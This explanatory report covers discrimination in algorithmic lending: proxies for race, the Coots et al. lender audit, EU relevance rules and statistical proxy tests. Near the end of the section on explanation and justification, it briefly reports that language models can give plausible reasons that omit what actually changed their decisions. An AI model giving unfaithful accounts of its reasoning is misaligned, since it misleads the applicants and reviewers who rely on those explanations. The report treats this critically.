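Gillis measured success by the area under the curve, or AUC. For a model that distinguishes older applicants from younger ones, the AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen older applicant above a randomly chosen younger one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Gillis obtained 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the local median and 0.90 for marital status. The variables were mostly traditional, and a lender with data on shopping or phone use could probably predict these traits more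 accurately.

These results show that the other inputs contained information about age, but a model trained to predict default will use that information only if it helps it do so. Gillis distinguishes two reasons why a protected characteristic might help. Race could help because it is correlated with something the lender cannot see, such as family wealth, in which case better data on wealth would make race less useful. But if age itself affects the chance of repayment, more data only makes age easier to reconstruct. With enough data, a model without the age field might make the same predictions as a model with it.

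Deleting a characteristic can also widen the gap that the deletion was supposed to close. Gillis illustrates this with a lender that wants to know applicants' ability but can only see whether they went to college. Suppose there are 900 white applicants and 100 minority applicants, and half of each group has high ability. High-ability people default 5% of the time and others 15%, so white and minority applicants both default at an average rate of 10%. The only applicants who went to college are all the high-ability white applicants and half the high-ability minority applicants, because colleges discriminated against the minority applicants.

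| | Actual default rate | Average prediction without race | Average prediction with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 10% | 9.8% | 10% |
| Minority applicants | 10% | 12.1% | 10% |

A model that excludes race gives everyone who did not attend college the same prediction, 14.5%. This is nearly right for the white applicants, who make up most of that group, but too high for the minority applicants, a third of whom have high ability. A model that includes race can learn that not attending college is a weaker sign of low ability for minority applicants, and it lowers their prediction to 11.7%.

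Including race would not always narrow the gap. If one group defaulted more often than the other inputs predicted, a lender whose model included race would charge that group more. Gillis concludes that nobody can predict whether including race will narrow or widen the gap.

### Deleting proxies and approving inputs

Lenders can also exclude other inputs that reveal a protected characteristic. When Gillis removed race and the ten variables most strongly correlated with it, the gap between the median predictions for white and minority borrowers shrank but did not close. Part of the reduction came from the model having less information, which pushed everyone's prediction towards the average. The remaining inputs can still reveal a lot about race in combination, even if each reveals little individually.

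There is also no agreed definition of a proxy. A rule could ban any input highly correlated with a protected characteristic, but most inputs lenders have always used, including income, are correlated with race. A rule could instead ban only inputs that have no predictive value except as a substitute for the characteristic. Even postcodes would pass this test, since house prices fall in some areas and not in others. In 2019 HUD proposed letting lenders defend an algorithm by showing that it did not rely on close proxies, but dropped the idea from its final rule.

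People's intuitions about which inputs are the worst proxies may also be wrong. Gillis reports that the mortgage variables predicted whether a borrower was Black more accurately than area of residence did. But the text gives an AUC of 0.86 for area and 0.79 for the mortgage variables, which implies the opposite. The figures may have been swapped, but the finding is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

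The strictest approach, like the reform that Prince and Schwarcz considered, allows only approved inputs. Bartlett, who co-wrote the loan audit described below, has proposed a statistical version of this approach called the Input Accountability Test. Gillis compared a model that had all the inputs except race with one limited to a few traditional inputs, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. The restricted model was less accurate and distinguished less between borrowers.

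Lower accuracy can hurt the people the rule is meant to help. In 2010, about 11% of American adults had no credit record, and another 8.3% had records too thin or too old to score. About 15% of Black and Latino consumers had no record, compared with 9% of white consumers. A lender limited to traditional inputs has little information about applicants without a scorable record, even if they have always paid their rent on time. Credit scores have traditionally ignored rent, so they measure reliability less well for groups that rent more often.

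### Phone types and scrolling speed

The natural way to choose inputs for an approved list is to ask whether each one has a sensible connection to repayment. Payment history passes easily, because people who paid past debts on time will probably pay future ones on time. Gillis argues that this method fails for the data that newer lenders collect.

Researchers studying a website that sold furniture on credit found that simple traces of a visit, such as the customer's device and operating system, predicted default slightly better than a credit bureau score. Buying a different phone would not make anyone more likely to repay, so phone type is presumably correlated with something else, such as income, but the data don't show what. The time an applicant takes to fill in an online form can also be predictive, and Gillis points out that the data don't show whether this is because it is related to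 a protected characteristic.

A lender can easily invent an explanation anyway. If people who scroll quickly through the loan terms defaulted more often, the lender could call them careless. If they defaulted less often, it could call them experienced borrowers who know what to look for. Either explanation would sound convincing, as in Selbst and Barocas's example of wolves and huskies.

People who choose a model's inputs by intuition can leave out good ones as well as include bad ones. Research on very small loans in poor countries suggests that borrowers may repay more reliably when they do so in public, because their reputation is at stake. Few people would think to add this to a list of income, debts, wealth and living costs, which already seems to cover the reasons people default. If the list leaves out more of what matters for minority borrowers than for others, it could make predictions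 for them worse.

This is a strong argument against using intuition to judge whether a feature predicts default, since a computer can measure that directly. It is a weaker argument for letting lenders use any feature that predicts default. If nobody can explain why filling in a form slowly predicts default, lenders can't rule out that using it penalizes people who are old, disabled or reading in a second language. Kiviat's survey respondents were also judging whether the data are an acceptable basis for a decision, which better prediction doesn't show.

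### What 79,251 loans earned

Gillis proposes that regulators examine a model's outcomes instead of its inputs. Coots and colleagues took a similar approach to studying a large American online lender, using 79,251 three-year personal loans it made in 2019. The lender's software approved and priced loans without human involvement and did not use race or sex. The researchers had every variable the software used, along with each borrower's monthly repayments. The lender had no record of borrowers' race or sex, so it estimated race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names.

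Comparing approval rates or interest rates between groups would not have shown whether the lender was treating the groups fairly, because they might differ in risk. Comparing default rates can also mislead. Suppose a lender judges everyone's risk correctly and lends to anyone with less than a 10% chance of default. Half the borrowers in group A have a 2% risk and half have an 8% risk. In group B, a quarter have a 2% risk and three-quarters have an 8% risk. The lender applied the same standard to everyone, but group A defaults at 5% and group B at 6.5%, which might suggest that it was more lenient with group B.

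Coots and colleagues compared profits instead, an idea that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Suppose the lender makes one-year loans, gets nothing back from those who default, and wants to earn 8%. It charges 10.2% interest to borrowers with a 2% risk and 17.4% to those with an 8% risk. If its estimates are right, it earns 8% on any group, however many risky borrowers the group contains. But if borrowers it rates at 8% default 9% of the time, it earns only 6.8% on them. An unusually low return on a group therefore suggests that the lender has underestimated the group's risk and charged it too little.

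The researchers combined all the loans in each group and calculated the group's annual rate of return. They also estimated what would happen if the lender added race and sex to its model.

| Group | Annual return | Change in approval rate with race and sex added (points) | Change in average interest rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | 7.7% | −3 | +0.8 |
| White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers | 8.3% to 8.8% | +1 | little change |
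| Men | 8.3% | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Women | 9.1% | +1.5 | little change |

Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men paid less for loans than others, and women paid more. The lender's attitude to risk doesn't explain this pattern. The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and Black and male borrowers were among the riskiest, so it should have earned slightly more from them. Shopping around doesn't seem to explain the pattern either, because the same gaps appeared when the researchers estimated what returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for.

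The most likely cause is miscalibration. A model is well calibrated for a group if, for example, about 10% of the members it gives a 10% risk of default do default. The lender would not share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same variables, without race or sex. Their model substantially underestimated the default rate for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women.

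The lender's interest rates suggest that its own model also makes these errors. Borrowers paying the same rate should carry about the same risk, but at any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

A model without race applies the same rule to everyone, so it will misjudge a group whose members default more or less often than others with the same records. Coots and colleagues suggest that some borrowers may have fewer friends and relatives who can help in a bad month, which a credit file would not show, but they do not know the actual reason. Leaving out race made Black borrowers look too safe here, whereas it made minority applicants look too risky in the college example.

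Adding race and sex to the researchers' model fixed the calibration for every group. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with the AUC rising from 0.665 to 0.667, so a lender that checked only that measure would have missed the miscalibration. But using race or sex to set prices is disparate treatment, which was illegal before the 2026 rule and still is. The lender could look for other variables that account for the differences between groups, though nobody knows what they are or whether it could collect them.

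Errors in the estimates of race mix the groups together, so the true gaps may be larger. The estimates also depend partly on where a person lives, so some of the improvement from adding estimated race may have come from adding information about neighbourhoods.

### Limiting inputs or judging outcomes

Supporters of input limits can accept all these findings, because some grounds for a decision may be wrong whatever their effects. Correcting the audited lender's model would mean counting race against Black applicants, who would get fewer loans and pay higher rates. Many people would reject this even if it made the predictions more accurate. Congress seems to have reasoned similarly when it restricted the use of age, marital status and income from public assistance, any of which might affect repayment.

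Input limits are also easy to check, whereas a loan officer who has met an applicant cannot prove that race played no part in the decision. But Gillis's results for age and marital status show that leaving race out of a model's inputs may be weak evidence that race played no part in its decisions.

Gillis proposes instead that a regulator test a lender's pricing model on hypothetical borrowers before the lender uses it on real ones. The regulator could then check whether the model charges "similarly situated" borrowers from different groups different prices, and whether it widens the gaps that existed under older methods. The CFPB once encouraged the second kind of comparison. The online lender Upstart reported to the agency that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16% lower.

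One objection is that someone still has to decide what makes two borrowers similar, which amounts to listing the relevant features again. Gillis accepts that this is a moral judgement but argues that the list only determines which differences can excuse a gap between groups. The lender can still use other data, such as rent payments, as long as it creates no large gap.

This answers the objection for groups, but it abandons the requirement that individuals be judged on relevant features. A model that penalized fast scrollers would pass if they were equally common in every group, and the applicants it rejected would have no grounds for complaint under this test. The profit test has the same limitation, and it also misses unfair refusals. If a lender turned away creditworthy minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans correctly, its profits would look the same for every group.

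A regulator could both keep race out of the model and use estimates of race to test the results. This would have uncovered the audited lender's errors without using race to set prices. But personal loans like these fall outside the Fair Housing Act, and the errors were apparently unintended. Unless a court rejects the CFPB's new reading of the statute, only state law could require a lender that found the same pattern today to fix it.

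## European rules that require relevant data

Four provisions of European Union law require data to be relevant: one in the general data protection rules, one in the consumer credit rules and two in the AI Act. American law, by contrast, requires lenders to disclose their reasons for refusing credit but seldom requires those reasons to be relevant. The European provisions differ in what the data must be relevant to and whether they cover features that a model infers.

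### Relevance to a stated purpose

The broadest provision is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. It requires the personal data an organisation uses to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purposes. The organisation chooses and states the purpose, and initially decides which data it needs. It must be able to show that it complies, so a data protection authority can ask for its reasoning. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

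When the purpose is prediction, the word "relevant" excludes very little. A lender estimating the risk of default can argue that any data that improve the estimate are relevant. The word "necessary" is stricter. In January 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered the case of a French railway company that made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought tickets online. It held that the company didn't need this information to write to its customers, because it could use a neutral greeting.

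A learned model is a harder case, because most of its inputs improve the predictions at least a little. A regulator could ask the lender to retrain the model without a disputed input and report the loss of accuracy. If the AUC falls from 0.700 to 0.699 without the applicant's phone brand, the brand is hardly necessary. But the GDPR sets no threshold for this loss, and a fall to 0.68 would be much harder to judge.

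The GDPR covers some inferred features because it applies to any information relating to an identifiable person. That includes a label such as "probably divorced" that a firm has inferred and stored. In 2022 the Court of Justice went further in a case about a Lithuanian law that required officials' declarations of interests to be published online. It held that a partner's name can count as sensitive data because it can indirectly reveal sexual orientation. Applied without limit, this reasoning would make most surnames sensitive because they can reveal ethnicity, even though a bank has to know its customers' names.

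Features that exist only inside a model are harder for a regulator to assess. The model calculates them from personal data, but nobody has labelled them, so someone would have to work out what they represent before judging whether they are relevant.

### Financial data for a credit check

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 leaves lenders less freedom to decide what is relevant. The text published by the Council of the European Union requires lenders to assess every applicant's creditworthiness using "relevant and accurate information" on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The information must also be necessary and proportionate to the loan, so a lender should need less of it for a €200 purchase in instalments than for a €30,000 car loan. Lenders may not use sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin, or any data from social networks.

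These limits matter because lenders have access to many other signals. *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI* (Langenbucher, 2022) lists some that might predict default, including social media friends, taste in music, typing errors and smartphone brand. The table shows how the directive seems to treat a few kinds of data.

| Data | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Payslips, living costs, existing loans | Allowed, if necessary and proportionate |
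| Missed payments in a credit database | Allowed, but credit history can't be the only basis |
| Medical records | Excluded as sensitive data |
| Social media friends | Excluded by name |
| Typing errors in text messages | Apparently excluded, because they are not financial information |
| Brand of smartphone | Doubtful, because a lender could call it evidence of income |

The last row depends on what "relevant" means, and the directive supports two readings. Its operative text refers to factors "relevant to verifying" whether the consumer will repay, and a phone's brand could be relevant in that sense if it predicts repayment. The preamble, which helps courts interpret the text, refers to factors that could "influence" a consumer's ability to repay. That is closer to causal relevance, which a phone's brand would lack.

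The directive also sets the purpose of the assessment, whereas the GDPR lets the organisation choose the purpose. A lender must carry out the assessment in the consumer's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt, so data that predict only profit are irrelevant.

Lenders must document their assessment procedures and keep the information they used. A supervisor could quickly compare a model's list of inputs with the directive. The list would not show what the model inferred from those inputs, and the article on creditworthiness doesn't mention inferences. A model that reads bank statements could infer illness from pharmacy payments or religion from donations, but the lender needs some spending data because it has to consider expenses. Giving the model monthly totals instead of individual payments would remove much of the detail behind such inferences. The directive doesn't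 specifically require this, but its requirement that data be necessary supports it.

### Input data under the AI Act

The AI Act imposes a similar duty on "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system, when the system is high-risk. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment and credit assessment among the high-risk uses. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must ensure that input data are "relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose", but only as far as they control the data.

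The company that develops the system defines its intended purpose, and the employer or bank then judges which data are relevant to that purpose. An employer that buys a résumé screener can decide which documents to upload, but it probably can't change which details the model weighs. If the vendor's instructions call for full résumés, the employer can upload them and argue that it has complied, even if the model gives higher scores to résumés in a particular font.

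The duty also does not cover features that a model infers. The Act's definition, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits input data to data "provided to or directly acquired by" the system, which excludes ethnicity that a model infers from a name. An inference becomes input data only when someone passes it to another system, as when a bank buys a "reliability score" from one company and enters it into its own model. Whether the duty covers an inference can therefore depend on whether a firm uses one model or two.

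An authority could ask for the system's logs as evidence. Deployers must keep these logs for at least six months if they control them. The logs may record what data the system received, but the Act doesn't specify how a deployer should show that the data were relevant. The Commission must issue guidelines on these duties, which could settle whether a correlation is enough to show relevance.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, added two measures that could help expose inferred features. Public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain documentation through the authorities that supervise AI systems. Deployers may also use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary. A bank that can't use ethnicity to assess applicants may therefore be able to use ethnicity data to test its model for proxies.

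### Scores that follow people between contexts

The AI Act's ban on social scoring treats relevance as a question of where the data came from. As quoted by Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, it covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or their "known, inferred or predicted" characteristics. Such a system is illegal if its score leads to either of two outcomes:

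- bad treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data arose
- bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour

This is the only one of the four provisions that explicitly mentions inferred features. If a housing agency bought months of data from a dating app, inferred that some users were unreliable and rejected them as tenants, it could not avoid the ban by arguing that the data never described anyone as "unreliable". The context test also doesn't depend on accuracy. Even if the dating data predicted unpaid rent quite well, the agency would still be using them in an unrelated context.

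It is difficult to decide which contexts are related. Late phone bills come from a different context than a mortgage, but both involve paying debts. The Act doesn't define "unrelated", so the authorities and ultimately the courts will have to. Its preamble says the ban should not affect lawful evaluations carried out for a specific purpose, which probably protects most credit scoring that follows the Consumer Credit Directive. The ban also applies only to evaluation "over a certain period of time", so it might not cover a tool that judges a candidate from one short video.

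An investigator would need to know where the data came from, what the system inferred from them and how the score affected people. Purchase contracts and data records could show where the data came from. Finding out what the system inferred may require access to the model.

### What an applicant can learn about a score

The GDPR gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, this right was weaker in credit scoring because one company calculated the score and another decided whether to lend. In *SCHUFA*, a case that reached the Court of Justice, a German credit bureau had given a rejected loan applicant a score and a general description of its method. It refused to disclose the inputs and weights, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender could not explain the score because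 it hadn't calculated it.

In December 2023 the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The bureau therefore owes the applicant an explanation, but the ruling left open how detailed it has to be. An adviser to the Court had recommended giving both general information about the factors' weights and the reasons for the individual result. Górski reports that a Dutch appeal court required only the general information and that an Austrian court took a similar view.

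*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but the company might satisfy the duty by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

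A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what change would have earned her a better score, and it can expose an irrelevant input. If she learns that another brand of phone would have raised her score, she can ask why the bureau uses phone brands at all, but the bureau chooses which changes to report.

The Court also limited the use of trade secrecy. A company that considers part of the explanation confidential must give that part to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The authority or court can therefore examine the inputs even if the applicant never sees them.

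The Consumer Credit Directive extends the right to an explanation to any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, so applicants don't have to show that the lender relied strongly on a score. They can also express a view and ask for a review of the decision. Under the preamble, the explanation should include the "main variables", but the article requires only the logic, risks, significance and effects of the processing.

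### Explanation and justification

Górski argues that even a good technical explanation gives applicants too little. A bank could report that being 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection, but the applicant would still not know why the bank was entitled to count age. Górski compares the bank to a judge, who has to connect the facts to the law through an argument that the losing side can contest, but doesn't have to describe their own brain activity or mood. A judge who relies on an expert cannot simply report that the expert decided the case, and Górski would hold a bank that buys a credit score to the same standard.

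On this view, lenders owe applicants a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. In support, Górski cites guidelines endorsed by the EU's data protection authorities, which call for firms to explain why they consider the categories of data "pertinent" and why a profile is relevant to the decision. Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a similar duty in 2018. Górski also points out that the directive requires an explanation of the significance and effects of the processing, as well as its logic.

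The argument addresses a gap in the technical methods, since a Shapley value can show that age lowered a score but not that age is an acceptable ground for lowering it. However, it is not clear that the directive already requires a full justification, because a lender could explain the "significance" of a factor by describing how much it mattered, without defending its use.

Separating the reasons that justify a decision from the process that produced it also risks hiding what influenced the decision. Górski suggests that language models could eventually write the justifications, using the case details and the output of technical explanation tools, with support from a layer of logical rules. But models can give plausible reasons that omit what changed their decisions, as the résumé and loan experiments found, so a written justification would still need a faithful technical explanation behind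 it.

### What applies in December 2026

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR: relevant and necessary data | In force since May 2018 |
| AI Act: ban on social scoring | In force since February 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Consumer Credit Directive: limits on data | Applies from 20 November 2026, through national laws |
| AI Act: relevant input data | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit |

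The AI Act dates come from the July amendment and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The duty on input data was due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed it along with most other high-risk rules because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The duty applies to a high-risk system in use before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining a credit model on new loans would count as a significant change.

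The credit rules depend on each country's legislation, and most countries were late in passing it. The deadline was November 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). In January 2026 the Commission gave more than 20 countries two months to report their laws in full, according to MLex's *EU tells more than 20 countries to apply consumer finance laws* (2026). CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* names 23, including Finland and Germany. Both now apply stricter credit checks. Demokraatti's *Velaksi ostaminen muuttui nyt* (2026) reports that Finnish lenders must consider the necessary information on income and expenses even for most interest-free credit. Tageblatt's *Neue Richtlinie bei Kreditvergabe* (2026) reports tighter rules for many kinds of credit in Germany.

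These rules have applied for only about two weeks, but a Finnish case from 2018 suggests what they could change. Finland's discrimination tribunal ruled against a credit company that had refused a man credit for an online purchase. The company had scored him using statistics on age, sex, first language and place of residence, without examining his income or payment record. He would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal had to treat this as discrimination. Under the new directive, a supervisor could object to the same assessment because it ignored his income and expenses, without having to show that it disadvantaged a protected group.

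## Two formal tests for proxies

The European rules require relevant data but don't specify how to measure relevance. American researchers have proposed two statistical tests that could help. The Input Accountability Test examines each input before a model uses it. Proxy-use analysis searches a finished model for steps that are associated with a protected attribute and also affect the decision.

### Height and strength in a prison

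*Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2020) derives the Input Accountability Test from court rulings under Title VII. Its main example is *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about a prison system that hired only guards above a minimum height and weight. The prison system argued that size indicated strength. The Court accepted that guards might need to be strong, but held that the prison system should have tested strength directly.

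To apply the test, a prison would take guards whose strength it has measured and fit a line:

height = *a* + *b* × strength + residual

The residual is the part of a guard's height that strength doesn't account for. Height passes if the residual is uncorrelated with sex. If height fails, the prison has to stop using it. The table applies the test to the height and grip force of six invented guards.

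| Guard | Strength (0–100) | Height (cm) | Height residual | Grip (kg) | Grip residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 40 | 157 | −4.0 | 32 | +2 |
| Woman | 60 | 163 | −6.4 | 36 | −4 |
| Woman | 80 | 169 | −8.8 | 52 | +2 |
| Man | 50 | 174 | +8.8 | 33 | −2 |
| Man | 70 | 180 | +6.4 | 49 | +4 |
| Man | 90 | 186 | +4.0 | 53 | −2 |

The best-fitting line for height is 144.2 + 0.42 × strength. It predicts that the strongest woman will be 177.8 cm tall, but she is 169 cm, so her residual is −8.8 cm. The women are on average 6.4 cm shorter than the line predicts and the men 6.4 cm taller, so height fails the test. If the job requires a strength of 60 and the prison sets a minimum height of 170 cm, it will accept a man who is too weak and reject two women who are strong enough.

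Grip passes the test even though the men average 45 kg and the women 40 kg, because the difference in strength accounts for the whole gap and the residuals average zero for each sex. An input can therefore pass even if it leads the prison to hire more men. The test is still stricter than criterion validation under the 1978 Guidelines. Height correlates with strength at 0.73 here, which would easily count as valid under the Guidelines in a larger group.

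A statistician could keep height and correct for the bias by adding sex to the model, but scoring men and women differently is disparate treatment. Bartlett and colleagues therefore prefer to exclude any input that fails, even if this makes the model somewhat less accurate. They argue that exclusion also encourages employers to look for better measures.

*Algorithmic Accountability*, a working paper by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, reports a larger simulation. A height minimum of 5 feet 10 inches rejected 93% of female applicants and 61% of male ones. The simulated women were weaker on average, so those rates alone don't show that the rule was unfair. But among 800 existing guards, women met the minimum 35 percentage points less often than men after accounting for strength. With a measurement of muscle mass, the same gap was only about 1 point and was not significant.

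The test does not check where the employer sets the pass mark. If the job requires a strength of 60 and the prison sets the pass mark at 80, even an exam that measures strength perfectly will reject qualified people, and it may reject more qualified women than men. Bartlett and colleagues would examine the pass mark separately, as a federal appeals court did with a transit authority's requirement that police applicants run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes.

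### Problems with the target and the sample

The prison can run the test only if it has a good measure of strength. If supervisors had rated each guard's strength by how tall the guard looked, the ratings would match height exactly, leaving no residual, and height would pass. Bartlett and colleagues give a real example of a biased target. An algorithm from the health insurer UnitedHealth used the cost of care to measure illness. Black patients had incurred lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care they needed.

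Researchers discovered that bias by comparing costs with another measure of illness. Bartlett and colleagues recommend a similar check, in which the employer treats the doubtful measure as an input and tests it against a more trustworthy one. In their simulation, supervisors marked women down, and their ratings failed the test against muscle mass.

Random error in the target can cause the opposite problem, making a fair input fail the test. Suppose a credit score correctly separates borrowers with a 5% chance of default from those with a 25% chance. Groups A and B are the same size, and 25% of group A and 75% of group B are high-risk. The score reflects only true risk, but the lender sees only who defaulted, and most high-risk borrowers repay. Based on actual defaults, the fitted model would predict that 48% of group A and 52% of group B have a high-risk score. That explains only 4 points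 of the 50-point gap. The other 46 go into the residual, so the score fails.

Many ordinary credit inputs would probably fail for the same reason. Bartlett and colleagues recognise that default is an imperfect measure of creditworthiness and suggest alternatives, such as an estimate based on borrowers' cash flow. Whether each input passed would then depend on the quality of that estimate.

In very large samples, even a trivial correlation can be statistically significant, which is a problem here as it is in validation studies. Bartlett and colleagues simulated 2 million guards and designed muscle mass to be an unbiased measure, but it failed the test because of a gap of 0.13 percentage points. They propose a further check called the d-value, the probability that the measure penalises a randomly chosen woman relative to a randomly chosen man. For muscle mass it was about 50%, so the measure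 put neither sex at a disadvantage. They would treat a departure from 50% as evidence of discrimination, with some allowance for chance, but a regulator would still have to decide how large a departure matters.

Inputs that pass individually can also form a proxy together. Suppose group A lives in the north-east and south-west of a town, and group B in the north-west and south-east. If the four quarters have equal populations, knowing that someone lives in the north reveals nothing about their group, and neither does knowing that they live in the east. Each input could pass on its own, but a model that uses both can identify the group exactly. Bartlett and colleagues suggest repeating the test on mathematical combinations of inputs, but they leave the details to others.

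An input can also fail the test without doing any harm. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) points out that a model may ignore a possible proxy, for example because other inputs are more informative. A counterfactual test on the proxy can show whether the model ignores it.

### Proxy use inside a model

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) proposed a test that accounts for how the model uses its inputs. It treats a model as a program made up of steps, such as the questions in a decision tree. The model has "proxy use" if the result of any step meets two thresholds, one for its association with the protected attribute and one for its influence on the decision.

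The association between a step's result *X* and the protected attribute *Z* is

*d* = 1 − [*H*(*X*|*Z*) + *H*(*Z*|*X*)] ÷ *H*(*X*,*Z*)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *H*(*X*|*Z*) is the uncertainty that remains about the step's result once the person's group is known, and *H*(*X*,*Z*) is the total uncertainty about both. The association is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. It must reach a threshold, ε.

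To measure influence, the analyst picks a random applicant, replaces the step's result with the result for another random applicant, and checks whether the decision changes. The share of swaps that change the decision must reach a second threshold, δ (delta).

A companion paper by Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, describes a bank that hides its use of race. In the following decision tree, a version of that example, applicants come in equal numbers from four postcodes, two entirely white and two entirely Black. In the white postcodes, the bank offers loans to applicants who have shown high interest in borrowing. In the Black postcodes, it offers loans only to those who have shown low interest and would probably not accept.

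| | High interest | Low interest |
|---|---|---|
| White postcodes | 100 offers to 100 applicants | 0 offers to 100 applicants |
| Black postcodes | 0 offers to 100 applicants | 100 offers to 100 applicants |

Half of each group receives an offer, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But every white applicant with high interest gets an offer, and no Black applicant with high interest does. The tree's final decision has an association of 0 with race, while its first question, whether the postcode is white, has an association of 1. Replacing an applicant's answer to that question with another applicant's changes it half the time, and each change reverses the decision, so the answer's influence on the decision is 0.5.

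The search software calculates both numbers for every step and returns the steps that meet the thresholds. Here it would return the question about postcodes. A person then decides whether that use is acceptable, since a proxy for race might also be a legitimate ground for a decision. Datta and colleagues call this person a "normative judgment oracle" and expect a company's legal, ethical and technical staff to fill the role.

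A proxy's association score can be much lower than its match rate. The postcode in the report's opening lending example matches an applicant's group 90% of the time, but its association is only 0.36. For two groups of equal size, a match rate of 75% gives an association of about 0.10.

The measure counts how well each variable predicts the other, because a one-way measure would flag nearly every model. A large set of inputs is usually enough to infer race, but race isn't enough to infer all the inputs. In the bank's case, the postcode itself has an association of only 0.5, because knowing that an applicant is white still leaves two possible postcodes. This protection weakens when ε is low. Suppose another bank lends in one white and one Black postcode, so that its rule has nothing to do with race. With ε at 0.1, the test would still flag the rule if reading the postcode counts as a step.

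### Rewriting the same decisions

The test depends on how someone wrote the program as well as on what it decides. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four conditions that each seem reasonable:

- Using the protected attribute directly counts as proxy use.
- Calculating an input from the other inputs, instead of receiving it, makes no difference.
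- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model whose inputs are unrelated to the attribute has no proxy use.

The conditions conflict because a proxy's effects can cancel out when a program combines its steps. Datta and colleagues therefore chose a definition that examines the steps as written.

This makes the test easier to evade. The bank could replace its tree with a list of the four combinations of postcode and interest that earn an offer. The decisions would be identical, but no step would separate white postcodes from Black ones, and the strongest association would fall from 1 to 0.5, which is the postcode's own association. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover a developer who deliberately hides a proxy. The method also requires full access to the program and data on each person's protected attribute.

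### Repairing a decision tree

If a reviewer rejects a step, the repair software replaces part of the program with a constant. It tries replacing the rejected step and nearby parts, then chooses the replacement that reduces accuracy the least while bringing the association or the influence below its threshold. In the bank's tree, it could fix the answer to "Is the postcode white?" as "yes". The bank would then offer loans to everyone whose interest is high. The software repeats the search until it finds no step that the reviewer would reject.

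In 2017 Datta and colleagues tried this on a decision tree that predicted high incomes from about 48,000 census records. They had left out marital status, but they found through the search that the tree relied on relationship status, a more detailed version of it. After they removed relationship status and retrained the tree, a new proxy appeared that combined age, sex and capital losses. Removing all three inputs might have made the model much less accurate. The repair instead removed only the proxy and left most of the tree unchanged.

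They also showed why a person has to review the results. One model predicted which students would get poor grades partly from short study time, which was a proxy for drinking alcohol. They considered this acceptable because study time is clearly relevant to grades. They were more worried by a model that used low education, which was associated with religion, to choose which women would see contraceptive advertising.

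The repair can remove the wrong feature. In a test of proxies for gender, Datta and colleagues found that relationship status revealed gender because its values included "husband" and "wife". The software kept the decision tree's question about relationship status and replaced a later one about education with a constant. This brought the proxy's influence below the threshold, but it removed a feature with a sensible connection to income and kept the one the researchers had judged inappropriate.

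Datta and colleagues had no general rule for choosing the thresholds. In data from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the dispute over New Haven's promotion exam, the whole procedure had an association of 0.044 with race, while the branches for the two ranks had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. They thought this difference revealed the issue behind the case. But all three would have passed under the ε of 0.1 that they used for marital status.

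### Features in the true process

Neither test defines which features are legitimate. The Input Accountability Test takes the target as given, and proxy-use analysis leaves the decision to a reviewer. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) offers a definition based mainly on British law. It imagines the true process that generates the outcome, which for a loan is everything that determines whether the borrower repays. A feature is non-legitimate if it plays no part in this process, so that it would add nothing to a prediction made with all the features that do.

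In their lending example, hair length may help a model predict default because it reveals gender, but it doesn't cause anyone to miss a payment. This is close to causal relevance, and it would exclude the sneaker colour that predicted runners' speed.

The definition is harder to apply to postcodes. Sargeant and Magnusson consider a postcode legitimate in flood insurance because it stands in for features of the land. But if an insurer already knew a house's elevation and distance from the river, the postcode might add nothing, just like hair length. The definition therefore seems to need an exception for features that stand in for legitimate ones, and someone has to establish what each feature stands in for.

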